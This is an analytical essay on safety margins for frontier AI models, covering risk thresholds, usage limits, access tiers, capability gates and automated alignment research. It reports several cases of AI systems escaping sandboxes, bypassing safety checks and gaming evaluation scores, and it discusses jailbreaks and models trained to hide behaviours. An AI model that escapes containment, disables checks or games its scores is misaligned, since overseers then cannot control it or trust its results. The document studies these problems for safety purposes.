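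Anthropic's second Risk Report came out in August. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on it, the rating for automated research was "low", but Anthropic was less confident in that rating because models had saturated its best task-based evaluations. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's production systems.

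METR examined the private version of that report as part of a wider assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, in which it estimated that recent progress was about twice as fast as before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

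The two findings are compatible. An early-warning threshold is supposed to lie below the point of danger, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. The delay is more worrying, because if METR is right, the company may have crossed its threshold before it publicly reported that the pace had not doubled.

Anthropic's view soon changed. In early November, it wrote in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra argued from METR's assessment that the company already had. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes an amendment of 10 November in which Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. The company based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, says that Anthropic does not consider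 the model to have met the threshold but is uncertain about this.

As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. Because the definition uses the word "expect", the warning can come before any model has shown the full effect, which is the purpose of a margin. Anthropic also declared the threshold met under that wording, so its earlier changes to the definition did not protect it from an inconvenient result.

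At this threshold, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits itself to the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, which include ambitious security projects, comprehensive logs of its AI development, and systematic tests of its models' alignment. Anthropic also promises to delay development, but only in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model past this threshold, or about to have one, can make such a case, while Anthropic's own precautions fall short of theirs.

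Faster progress also reduces how long any margin lasts. A sixfold margin lasts about nine months at tenfold growth a year, and less than five months if progress doubles in speed.

### Fixed margins and repeated testing

Frequent tests let a developer keep a smaller margin, because fewer new gains can build up between them. With threefold growth a year, a developer that tests every six months and takes two months to respond needs a margin of 0.3 powers of ten. One that tests monthly and responds within a month needs 0.08, while a single margin meant to last three years must be 1.4. The reduction from regular testing is larger than the whole band in the earlier example, so a developer that can keep testing a closed model has good reason to do so.

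Each round of evaluation takes money and staff time. METR aimed for evaluations that take less than a month and cost less than $2 million, and estimated that ten a year would cost $20 million. A developer that tested at every doubling of effective compute would start a new round about every three and a half months, and might need to run several at once to avoid interrupting training.

Testing too often can also make each test worse. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six because frequent evaluations were keeping its teams from running thorough ones. At threefold growth a year, halving the interval from six months to three reduces the required margin by 0.12 orders of magnitude. If the rush makes the team miss a 1.5× gain, the elicitation gap grows by 0.18, which more than cancels that reduction.

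Repeating a test doesn't correct errors that every round shares. A model that holds back in one test can hold back in the next. A saturated set of tasks gives the same high score however much the model improves. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had become saturated by August. In these cases the developer needs harder tasks, training that brings out hidden ability, or a larger margin.

METR expected that a developer whose model reached a threshold of concern would often pause and build better evaluations, but warned that the developer would be under intense pressure to design them so that the model passed. Fixing a margin in advance, or having an outside team choose the new tests, makes it harder to act on that pressure.

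A developer's situation can also change between scheduled assessments. Anthropic said that its pace had not doubled, then declared its threshold met less than three months later. Three months is the shortest interval its policy sets between Risk Reports. A new training method could produce a similar jump in elicited capability soon after a test, and the developer would learn of it at the next one.

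Repeated testing can't replace a safety margin when the developer can't undo what happens between tests. Released or stolen weights are the clearest example, but a closed model can also cause irreversible harm. A bad result on the next test comes too late if customers have already collected the model's answers about a weapon, or if an internal agent has already tampered with its successor's training.

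## Limiting compute, tools and knowledge to stay below the danger threshold

A developer can make a model less dangerous by withholding what elicitation needs, such as tokens, tools and knowledge. The same limits can also make the model less useful for research. Suppose a limit takes c_D powers of ten off the gain for danger and c_R off the gain for research. Both edges then move to stronger models, and:

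new width = old width + c_D − c_R

A limit widens the band only if it hinders attackers more than it hinders researchers. But a limit that hinders both equally can still help a developer whose model is already too strong. With the invented edges of 26 and 27 and a tenfold gain for both purposes, the band runs from 25.0 to 26.0, so a model at 26.4 is over the danger threshold. A limit that raises both edges by 0.9 moves the band to 25.9–26.9, which puts the model inside it. The model can then do only as much research as an unlimited model at 25.5.

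### Token caps

By the exchange rate given earlier, cutting a task's allowance from 50 million tokens to 2.5 million reduces the model's capability about as much as training it with a tenth of the compute. The cap rules out the longest tasks first because they need the most tokens.

Suppose an hour of human work takes 2 million tokens, and a developer caps each task at 10 million. The table uses the lowest and highest exponents in the AI Security Institute's power law.

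| Task | Human time | Tokens needed | Fits under the cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty training script | 1 hour | 2 million | yes |
| Attack a simulated company network | 20 hours | 16–40 million | no |
| Design, run and write up an alignment experiment | 40 hours | 26–80 million | no |

The cap allows tasks of up to 5 to 10 hours. It blocks both the network attack and the week-long experiment, and raising it enough to allow the experiment would also allow the attack. A cap can block the attack while allowing the research only if the attack needs more tokens. The experiment may also need more tokens than estimated. The AI Security Institute cites a test in which models rebuild existing software from scratch. A recent model used up to a billion tokens in that test on work that would take an engineer weeks.

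For now, a cap may hinder open-ended research less than this example suggests. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote poor papers with more than half of their credits unspent. A cap will hinder research more as agents get better at long projects.

People can get round a cap on each task by splitting the work. If a researcher divides the 40-hour experiment into 40 pieces and spends 15 minutes specifying and checking each one, the project takes 10 hours of the researcher's time, a fourfold speed-up. An attacker can do the same by saving the agent's notes and starting a new session. A per-task cap therefore mainly stops people who couldn't plan the attack themselves. To stop skilled attackers, the developer has to cap each account's total use, which also restricts the heaviest legitimate users.

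A cap also restricts models less over time, because newer models finish some tasks with fewer tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the UK's hardest simulated network typically cost less than half as much as GPT-6 Astra's, so a spending cap that stopped most of the older model's attacks would have allowed many of the newer model's.

### Limits on parallel copies

If each attempt at an attack has a 2% chance of success, there is an 87% chance that at least one of 100 independent copies of a model succeeds when each tries once, and a 10% chance with five copies. A limit on how many copies run at once only slows the attacker, who can still make 100 attempts in 20 rounds of five. To keep the chance at 10%, the developer has to limit the total number of attempts.

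Limiting the number of copies of a model probably hinders conceptual alignment research less than it hinders attackers, because extra attempts add little when the model can't tell which one is best. Where a program can score engineering research, the limit would hinder that research about as much as it hinders hacking, partly by removing some of the benefit of teams of agents.

### Restricted tools

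An agent without a network connection can't reach a company's servers, download attack software or write to anyone. Alignment experiments depend much less on the internet, because a developer can provide the code, computers and models to study on a closed network, along with a stored copy of the research literature. Epoch AI's agents, for example, worked on a new training method without internet access. Being unable to run code would have hindered them far more.

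Cutting off a model's internet access is one of the more selective limits when the danger is an attack on outside computers. It does much less to prevent the development of biological weapons, because a person can read the model's advice and do the laboratory work.

The restriction also has to hold when the model itself tries to get around it, including agents like those that attacked real targets during AISI's July tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment it was working in, to read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. Anthropic's own monitoring caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and starting helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses,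 and the model was trying to finish the user's task. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) mentions that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also escaped a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online.

### One model under two access regimes

Access tiers give different people different amounts of a model's ability. In June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organizations that defend computer systems or run critical infrastructure.

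Fable's safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse. When they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or copying Fable's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. This reduces the danger because Opus 4.8 can't reason well enough to complete the high-risk requests, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

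Fable 5 made no progress on offensive hacking tasks in tests that blocked flagged requests outright, but nobody tried to evade the safeguards in these tests. Participants in a public bounty did try, and in over 1,000 hours they found no universal jailbreak, which is a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. AISI, however, made progress towards one in a short test.

The arrangement was still in place in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says both are the same underlying model. All users can access Fable 5.2, and organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply for Mythos 5.2.

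Tiers let a company sell a model that would otherwise be too dangerous to offer. Anthropic judged in September that the model behind Fable 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but it released Fable 5.1 to the public with biological safeguards. The danger from ordinary customers depends on how well the filters work and how strong the fallback model is. According to the blog post *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. A developer therefore has to test the fallback as carefully as the main model, and retest whenever it switches to a stronger fallback.

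Most users of Fable 5 lost little, since more than 95% of sessions never fell back to another model. Biologists lost much more, because most biology and chemistry questions initially went to Opus 4.8. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Better filters can recover some of the lost usefulness, but not all. paddo points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench because cyber safeguards affected tasks that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

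Alignment researchers outside Anthropic face a further problem, because their work can look like work on building a stronger model. Anthropic also put safeguards on requests about developing frontier language models, and users could not see when these applied. An outside evaluator might therefore have mistaken a restricted answer for the model's best. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Anthropic's later admission that hiding the safeguards was "the wrong tradeoff" and its promise that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

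### Removing dangerous material from training

Moonshot tried to limit the cyber knowledge in Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related material from its training text and reinforcement learning environments, while keeping general coding, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). The company announced the model in October 2026, with the weights due by 4 November. It said it did not want to release open weights that would push the limit of cyber capability further.

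Constantin gives results from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and kept the released model below its open rival. But the score still rose by 48 points over K3, compared with 57 for the version that kept the material, so about five-sixths of the improvement in hacking came without the cyber data. Kimi's technical announcement suggests that this improvement came from general training, since K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more reinforcement learning, spread over hundreds of kinds of task. A model that has learned to write code, use tools and persist through long jobs has most of the skills it needs to exploit software.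 The cuts also presumably left in place whatever K3 had already learned about hacking.

The cuts do not seem to have reduced usefulness much. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just below Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. Comparing coding scores with and without the cuts would be better evidence, since the extra training could have hidden a loss. People who secure software would lose some help, and so would alignment researchers who build tests for hacking ability.

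Data removal probably widens the band a little in this case, because it lowered a dangerous skill and left general coding strong. Reversing it means teaching the model the missing skill. That takes more work than removing refusals, but a small group could do it, as Li and colleagues showed with other open models.

### Gates inside the model

Filters leave the model's ability intact, while removing training data takes the ability away from everyone. *Capability-Gated Language Models* (Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata, 2026) proposes a way to give different users different levels of ability from one set of weights.

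The method rewrites parts of the model as a product of two smaller matrices, so that each part becomes a numbered series of components. A gate can keep the whole series or drop components from the end. The main test model, Qwen3-1.7B, has 84 places for a gate, with ten settings each. A search then looks for settings that lower the model's score on a subject forbidden to a given user while leaving its scores on other subjects alone. These settings are the user's *profile*.

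Suppose each profile sets two gates from 1 to 10. A biology restriction sets them to 3 and 10, and a chemistry restriction sets them to 10 and 5. A user under both restrictions gets the lower setting at each gate, 3 and 5. If one user has only the biology restriction and another has only the chemistry restriction, they can pool their answers and together reach the higher settings, 10 and 10, the same as the unrestricted model. A developer who wants to keep a subject from a group therefore has to restrict it for every member.

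Vanagas and colleagues found that combining restrictions approximately preserves the security each one provides. When they added a second restriction, the first subject stayed suppressed, and the average score on new questions about it fell by a further 1.8 to 2.8 points. Combining restrictions does not reliably preserve the model's usefulness, because restrictions that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose the model favors the correct option by 5 units and each restriction reduces that lead by 3. The model then answers correctly under either restriction alone but incorrectly under both. In one combination, the model lost 3 of the 92 questions this way that it had answered correctly under each restriction alone. Vanagas and colleagues prove that no general limit on such losses exists.

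The gates themselves were weak. On questions that the search had not used, suppression fell by half or more. For cybersecurity, every profile the search found harmed the model's general text prediction more than the limit allowed, and the one that harmed it least did not reduce the hacking score at all. The experiments used two models with 1.7 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions. They show that combining gates need not undo a restriction, but a developer couldn't yet use these gates to make a frontier model safe.

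The finding about usefulness is still a reason to test limits together. Suppose a research task takes 6 million tokens with internet access and 15 million without it, because the agent has to work out what it could have looked up. The agent can complete the task with either a cap of 10 million tokens or no internet access, but not with both limits.

### Stolen weights and outside compute

The main objection to these limits is that most apply only to a service the developer runs. The table shows whom each limit restricts.

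| Limit | Customers | Agents inside the company | Someone with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token caps | yes, if they cover the whole account | yes | no |
| Limits on copies | yes, if they cover total attempts | yes | no |
| Restricted tools | hardly, since customers can connect their own | yes | no |
| Access tiers | yes, unless they evade the filters | only if the company applies them to its own staff | no |
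| Data removal | yes | yes | until they retrain the model |
| Gates | yes | yes | no |

Someone who steals the model's weights can run it without a token cap and give it any tool. Vanagas and colleagues exclude this case because their gates stop working if the weights are changed. Even without theft, a model could get round a cap by renting computers or passing part of a job to another company's AI. Cutting off internet access blocks those routes as long as the model can't escape its sandbox, so a token cap on an internal agent is much more effective when its network access is restricted.

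Limits on a service still widen the band as long as the weights stay secure. In the earlier guarded-service example, suppose tighter limits reduce the customers' gain from 5× to 2×. This raises the band's upper edge from 26.3 to 26.7. If the developer exempts its own researchers, who get a 10× gain, the lower edge stays at 25.0. The band is then 1.7 powers of ten wide instead of 1.3, and at tenfold growth a year the strongest models spend about five more months in it.

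Limiting customers' compute, tools and knowledge works for dangers that come from customers. It doesn't change the threshold at which the model itself becomes dangerous when it works without those limits inside the company. To stay below that threshold, the company has to limit its own research agents, so it gets less research from them.

The danger threshold would still be 25.7 for a state with stolen weights and a 20× gain. A model at 26.5 is therefore in the band while its weights are secure, but far above the danger threshold as soon as someone steals them. A developer who uses limits to justify training such a model needs better security than one who stops at 25.5. Limits also become less useful as open models catch up, because an attacker can then use an open model without limits.

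## Elicitation aimed only at alignment research

Limits on compute and tools reduce danger, but inside a company they also restrict research. The other way to widen the band is to get more alignment research out of weaker models. Scaffolds, data and training made for that purpose would raise g_R but have little effect on g_D, so the lower edge would fall and the upper edge would barely move.

Take the invented band that runs from 25.0 to 26.0 when everyone gets a tenfold gain. An extra 5× gain for alignment research alone moves the lower edge to 24.3 and widens the band from 1.0 to 1.7. Some of the gain may spill over into dangerous work, though. If G is the extra gain and s is the share of it, in powers of ten, that also helps danger, then:

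added width = (1 − s) × log₁₀ G

With G = 5, the band grows by 0.7 if nothing spills over, by 0.35 if half does, and not at all if everything does.

There is some reason to expect large gains from this kind of elicitation. Carlsmith points out that AIs are generally much better at tasks where people have tried hard to make them good. For alignment research, that effort includes building scaffolds and getting reinforcement learning to work. The field is also young, so there are few examples of good work to train on and few experts to give feedback. A capable model may do poor alignment research only because nobody has made this effort.

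### Agents that audit other models

An alignment audit checks a model for unintended behaviour, such as concealing a goal. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that Anthropic built to do these audits and tested on model organisms.

| Agent | Task | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden goal | 13% of runs succeeded, or 42% with many runs pooled | Clings to its first ideas |
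| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a behaviour that a researcher names | 88% of runs told models with the behaviour from models without it | Subtle or rare behaviours |
| Red-teamer | Hold hundreds of conversations and flag worrying behaviour | Found 7 of 10 implanted behaviours | A person has to read many transcripts |

Three of four human teams had found the same hidden goal. Pooling findings from several runs also helped less than one might expect. If runs with a 13% success rate were independent, a group of four would include at least one right answer 43% of the time. Either the runs made the same early mistakes, or the agent that combined their findings often failed to choose the right answer. Anthropic also developed the investigator on the same model it used for the test, which may have raised the score.

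The evaluation builder did much better than the models in METR's study, whose evaluation designs METR found useless. But Anthropic's researchers had already chosen the behaviour to test for, which is probably the harder part.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, compared auditing tools on a larger scale:

1. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.
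2. They trained it further not to confess. With two ways of implanting each behaviour and two ways of discouraging confession, this gave 56 models.
3. An agent running Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, usually with one extra tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens.
4. The agent made ten guesses, and another AI judged whether any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and set of tools.

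| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Simple sampling tools, such as one that makes the model continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The raw-text tool, with a second AI writing many inputs for it | 58.0% |
| Summaries of automated conversations with the model | 30.9% |
| A method that pushes the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The second and third rows show the effect of elicitation. The raw-text tool could already expose the hidden behaviours, but the agent never used it in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Having a second AI write the inputs added about 23 points.

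Most of that gain came from models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confession, no tool added more than 2.1 points. Nobody knows which group a deceptive frontier model would resemble, so it would be unwise to count on the 58%.

Interpretability tools, which read or change a model's internal activity, gave mixed results. One raised the agent's success at finding a bias against AI regulation from 1 run in 16 to 8. But a tool that only forced the first words of the model's answers, also with a second AI's help, reached 15. The honesty method was counterproductive because it led models to admit to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents also often had the right evidence but failed to form the right hypothesis from it. This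 is a failure of general reasoning, which a better auditing tool may not fix.

### Automated researchers with a score to improve

Other agents try to repair faults. In April 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, on the problem mentioned earlier of training a strong model under a weaker one's supervision. Both models were small. The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student had 4 billion. The score is the share of a gap recovered, as in the earlier test of open models trained on a frontier model's answers. Here a score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as a student trained on correct labels.

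Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing findings and code, and reached 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, this took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents cheated in several ways, none of which Wen and colleagues had predicted. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, so they could change one answer, see whether the score rose, and learn the correct label. Some did this for the five answers they were least sure of. Others tried many random starting points and kept the one that scored best. On a programming task, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, which made the weak teacher irrelevant.

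Not all of the methods were tricks. The best one also worked on mathematics and programming problems, and another worked on mathematics but not programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they applied it badly. Until somebody gets such a method to work at full scale, the 0.97 is better evidence of skill at improving a score than of progress on supervising strong models.

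Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, guarded against cheating more carefully. Their agents, which ran Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten known faults, including deception, flattery of users' beliefs and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault:

1. Four agents survey the research literature.
2. Five others each choose a method and write a short paper on it before seeing any result.
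3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the model on three to five benchmarks and disqualifies the method if general ability has clearly fallen.
6. The agents read one another's results and start again, for up to 48 hours.

The score is the geometric mean, across benchmarks, of the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves. A method that achieves 90%, 90% and 0% scores zero, so an agent cannot succeed by neglecting one benchmark.

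The leading method for each fault also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method did better than the researchers' best, which took the agents 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. The monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts.

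In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early, partly trained version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, the trained version scored 65% on an automated alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimizing for that audit, so the 65% probably overstates how well aligned the trained version was. Still, a weaker model may be able to do some of the work of aligning the strongest one in the band.

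Methods for eliciting research do not seem to transfer reliably between projects. Wen and colleagues got better results when they gave each agent a different starting direction. Chen and colleagues, using a newer model on different problems, found that starting from people's ideas made no difference.

### How much of the gain would spill over

It helps to separate what the agents produce from the set-up that makes them productive. Chen and colleagues checked the agents' products for lost ability in mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following. The check looked only for declines, so it would not have caught a method that made a model better at hacking. But nothing about training a model to stop flattering people makes such an improvement likely.

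However, the same loop of proposing, training, scoring and sharing would still run if somebody replaced the deception benchmarks with a hacking benchmark. The table roughly sorts the kinds of gain by how far each would probably spread.

| Source of the gain | Example | Probable spillover |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the field | A survey of methods against flattery | small |
| Auditing tools | Making a model continue raw text | small for hacking, larger for getting round refusals |
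| Shared results and code | The agents' forum | large |
| Planning and analysis of experiments | Testing an idea cheaply before a full run | large |

Chen and colleagues give a rough indication of how much each ingredient contributes. On flattery, removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the forum lowered it from 23.3% to 17.1%. So the survey, the narrower ingredient, mattered at least as much as the more general forum. But each figure comes from a single run, and the two runs with nothing removed differed by 6 points.

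Wen and colleagues note that agents that choose their own next experiment benefit from any general improvement in planning and analysis. Conversely, training a model to plan alignment experiments better would probably make it better at planning other experiments. A developer could estimate s by giving the same agent a hacking test with and without its alignment tools and training.

### Whether alignment scores measure something separate

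If an alignment score tracks general ability, an agent that improves it does little to widen the band. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that many safety benchmarks do track general ability. The paper tested 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks and used the weighted combination of their results that varied most across the models as a capability score. It then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability.

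| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | understanding of long passages, used in research on supervising strong AI | 89% |
| ETHICS | knowledge of moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| GPQA | hard science questions, also used in supervision research | 78% |
| CrowS-Pairs | social stereotypes | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI | harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −50% |
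| Sycophancy | resisting the user's preferred answer | −67% |

On every measure, a higher score means a safer model, so the negative correlations show more capable models behaving worse. For comparison, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that many methods for supervising strong AI are relabelled general capability work.

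That conclusion goes a little too far, because the correlations show what tends to happen as models get stronger, and a particular method can still improve one score without improving the other. But the correlations are a good reason to be suspicious of an "alignment" gain measured on any of the first four benchmarks.

Later studies found that the answer depends on the behaviour and the metric. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' general quality and their tendency to avoid dangerous tools. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well up to 22 models spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A measure that credits models for correctly identifying both safe and unsafe cases correlated at 0.71 with general knowledge, but the share of safe cases they recognized correlated at only 0.16. The test's official score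 was a worse measure than either, because a model that called everything unsafe would beat five of the 21 models with valid results. An automated researcher told to raise that score could do so by teaching a model to call every case unsafe.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared 56 benchmarks on 53 models. They found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models quite differently, and that one widely reported test of bias behaved more like a test of reasoning. A developer therefore can't treat "alignment" as one quantity for agents to increase. Requiring progress on several benchmarks at once, as Chen and colleagues did, partly addresses this problem.

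### Training models for research that people cannot grade

All of these agents worked on tasks that had a score. Much of alignment research has no score, and training a model on people's approval instead may teach it to write convincing papers rather than correct ones.

Suppose half of a model's papers are correct, and reviewers accept every correct paper and 20% of the wrong ones. They accept 60% of the papers, and 83% of those they accept are correct. Training then makes the wrong papers more persuasive, so that reviewers accept 80% of them. The acceptance rate rises to 90%, but only 56% of the accepted papers are correct. A developer who judged usefulness by acceptance rate would think the threshold for usefulness had fallen, even though the accepted research had become less reliable.

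*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that this can happen even if the models are not deliberately deceptive. Training concentrates a model's mistakes among those that reviewers miss, and some will be of kinds that people don't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Later experiments expose such errors in most sciences, but in alignment they may be discovered only after a developer has deployed a dangerous model.

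Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its next model is secretly hostile, and ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it is hostile. If the papers are independent, the risk falls to about 0.1%. If all ten rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and the results are not evidence either way when it is false, the risk is about 5%.

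One reply is to begin with research that experiments or formal proofs can check. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is like this and is optimistic about automating it. Developers could then use these automated researchers to develop ways of evaluating the rest, such as better ways to supervise models and detect hidden motives. Wen and colleagues chose their problem partly because a general way for weak supervisors to train strong models would help with work that nobody can grade directly.

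A commenter on Carlsmith's essay *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual work, because somebody has to decide whether an experiment measures what the researchers think it measures, and feedback from the experiment does not settle that. Bowkis and colleagues add that skill on easy tasks may not carry over to hard ones, and that a developer who can't grade the hard tasks can't check whether it did. They suggest practising on tasks that experts can grade but non-experts can't, and on research finished after the model's training cutoff.

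In *Training AI to do alignment research*, Clymer (2025) proposes training agents in the general habit of seeking the truth. Developers would set research questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment. Graders would reward agents for responding well to evidence and noticing important uncertainties, so they would not need to know the answer. As a test, developers could withhold everything published after 2020 and see whether the agents forecast later events and rediscover major results. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start, but argues that it only has to produce better conclusions than people would reach unaided.

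Critics in the comments doubt that a model's good habits would carry over to harder work. The bad research that worries them is subtly wrong, so graders would mistake some of it for good research and reward it in training. A model might also notice which questions people can grade. Preventing this would mean restricting what the model knows, perhaps so much that it would be a poor research assistant.

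The disagreement matters less to a developer who wants faster research than to one who wants to hand decisions over to AI. Another commenter suggests that models able to do week-long machine-learning tasks could speed up safety work by 5 to 10 times, even without interesting ideas, if they were cheap and fast enough. A sceptic replies that this would require such tasks to make up more than 90% of the necessary work, and doubts that they do.

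Clymer's proposal also widens the band less than training on checkable alignment problems might, because an agent that weighs evidence well will also be better at finding out how to break into a network. So the proposal, which of these approaches depends least on people being able to recognize good alignment research, probably has an s close to 1.

### How much to spend, and who else gains

Carlsmith thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research, and lists a shortage of money, computing and staff among the serious ways the effort could fail. The costs so far are small. Wen and colleagues spent $18,000, less than 1% of the $2 million that METR once allowed for a single dangerous-capability evaluation. Chen and colleagues estimate that running an agent costs about $4 an hour, not counting the computers that train the models, and paid their human researchers $150.

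Adding more agents will not help for long without more good problems for them to work on. Wen and colleagues think the main bottleneck is shifting from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't exploit. Extra money would probably do the most good if spent on designing these evaluations, and much of it would have to pay for people. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may fall behind as the remaining faults get harder to observe. An agent can test hundreds of fixes if each test takes 30 minutes, but a fault that appears only after days of independent work takes days to measure each time.

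The objection to spending more is that the same tools could speed up capabilities research. This is most plausible for the shared set-up and for training in research skill. A method that gets a strong model to perform well despite poor labels would also help any company with a valuable task and poor labels for it.

The harm this does depends on what other users already have. A large company's capabilities staff probably have agents that plan experiments and share results, so an alignment team's version would add little for them, but outsiders may gain more. Chen and colleagues have published their code, so other safety researchers can build on their loop, and so can everyone else. A developer can keep the general parts private and publish the benchmarks, auditing tools and repaired models.
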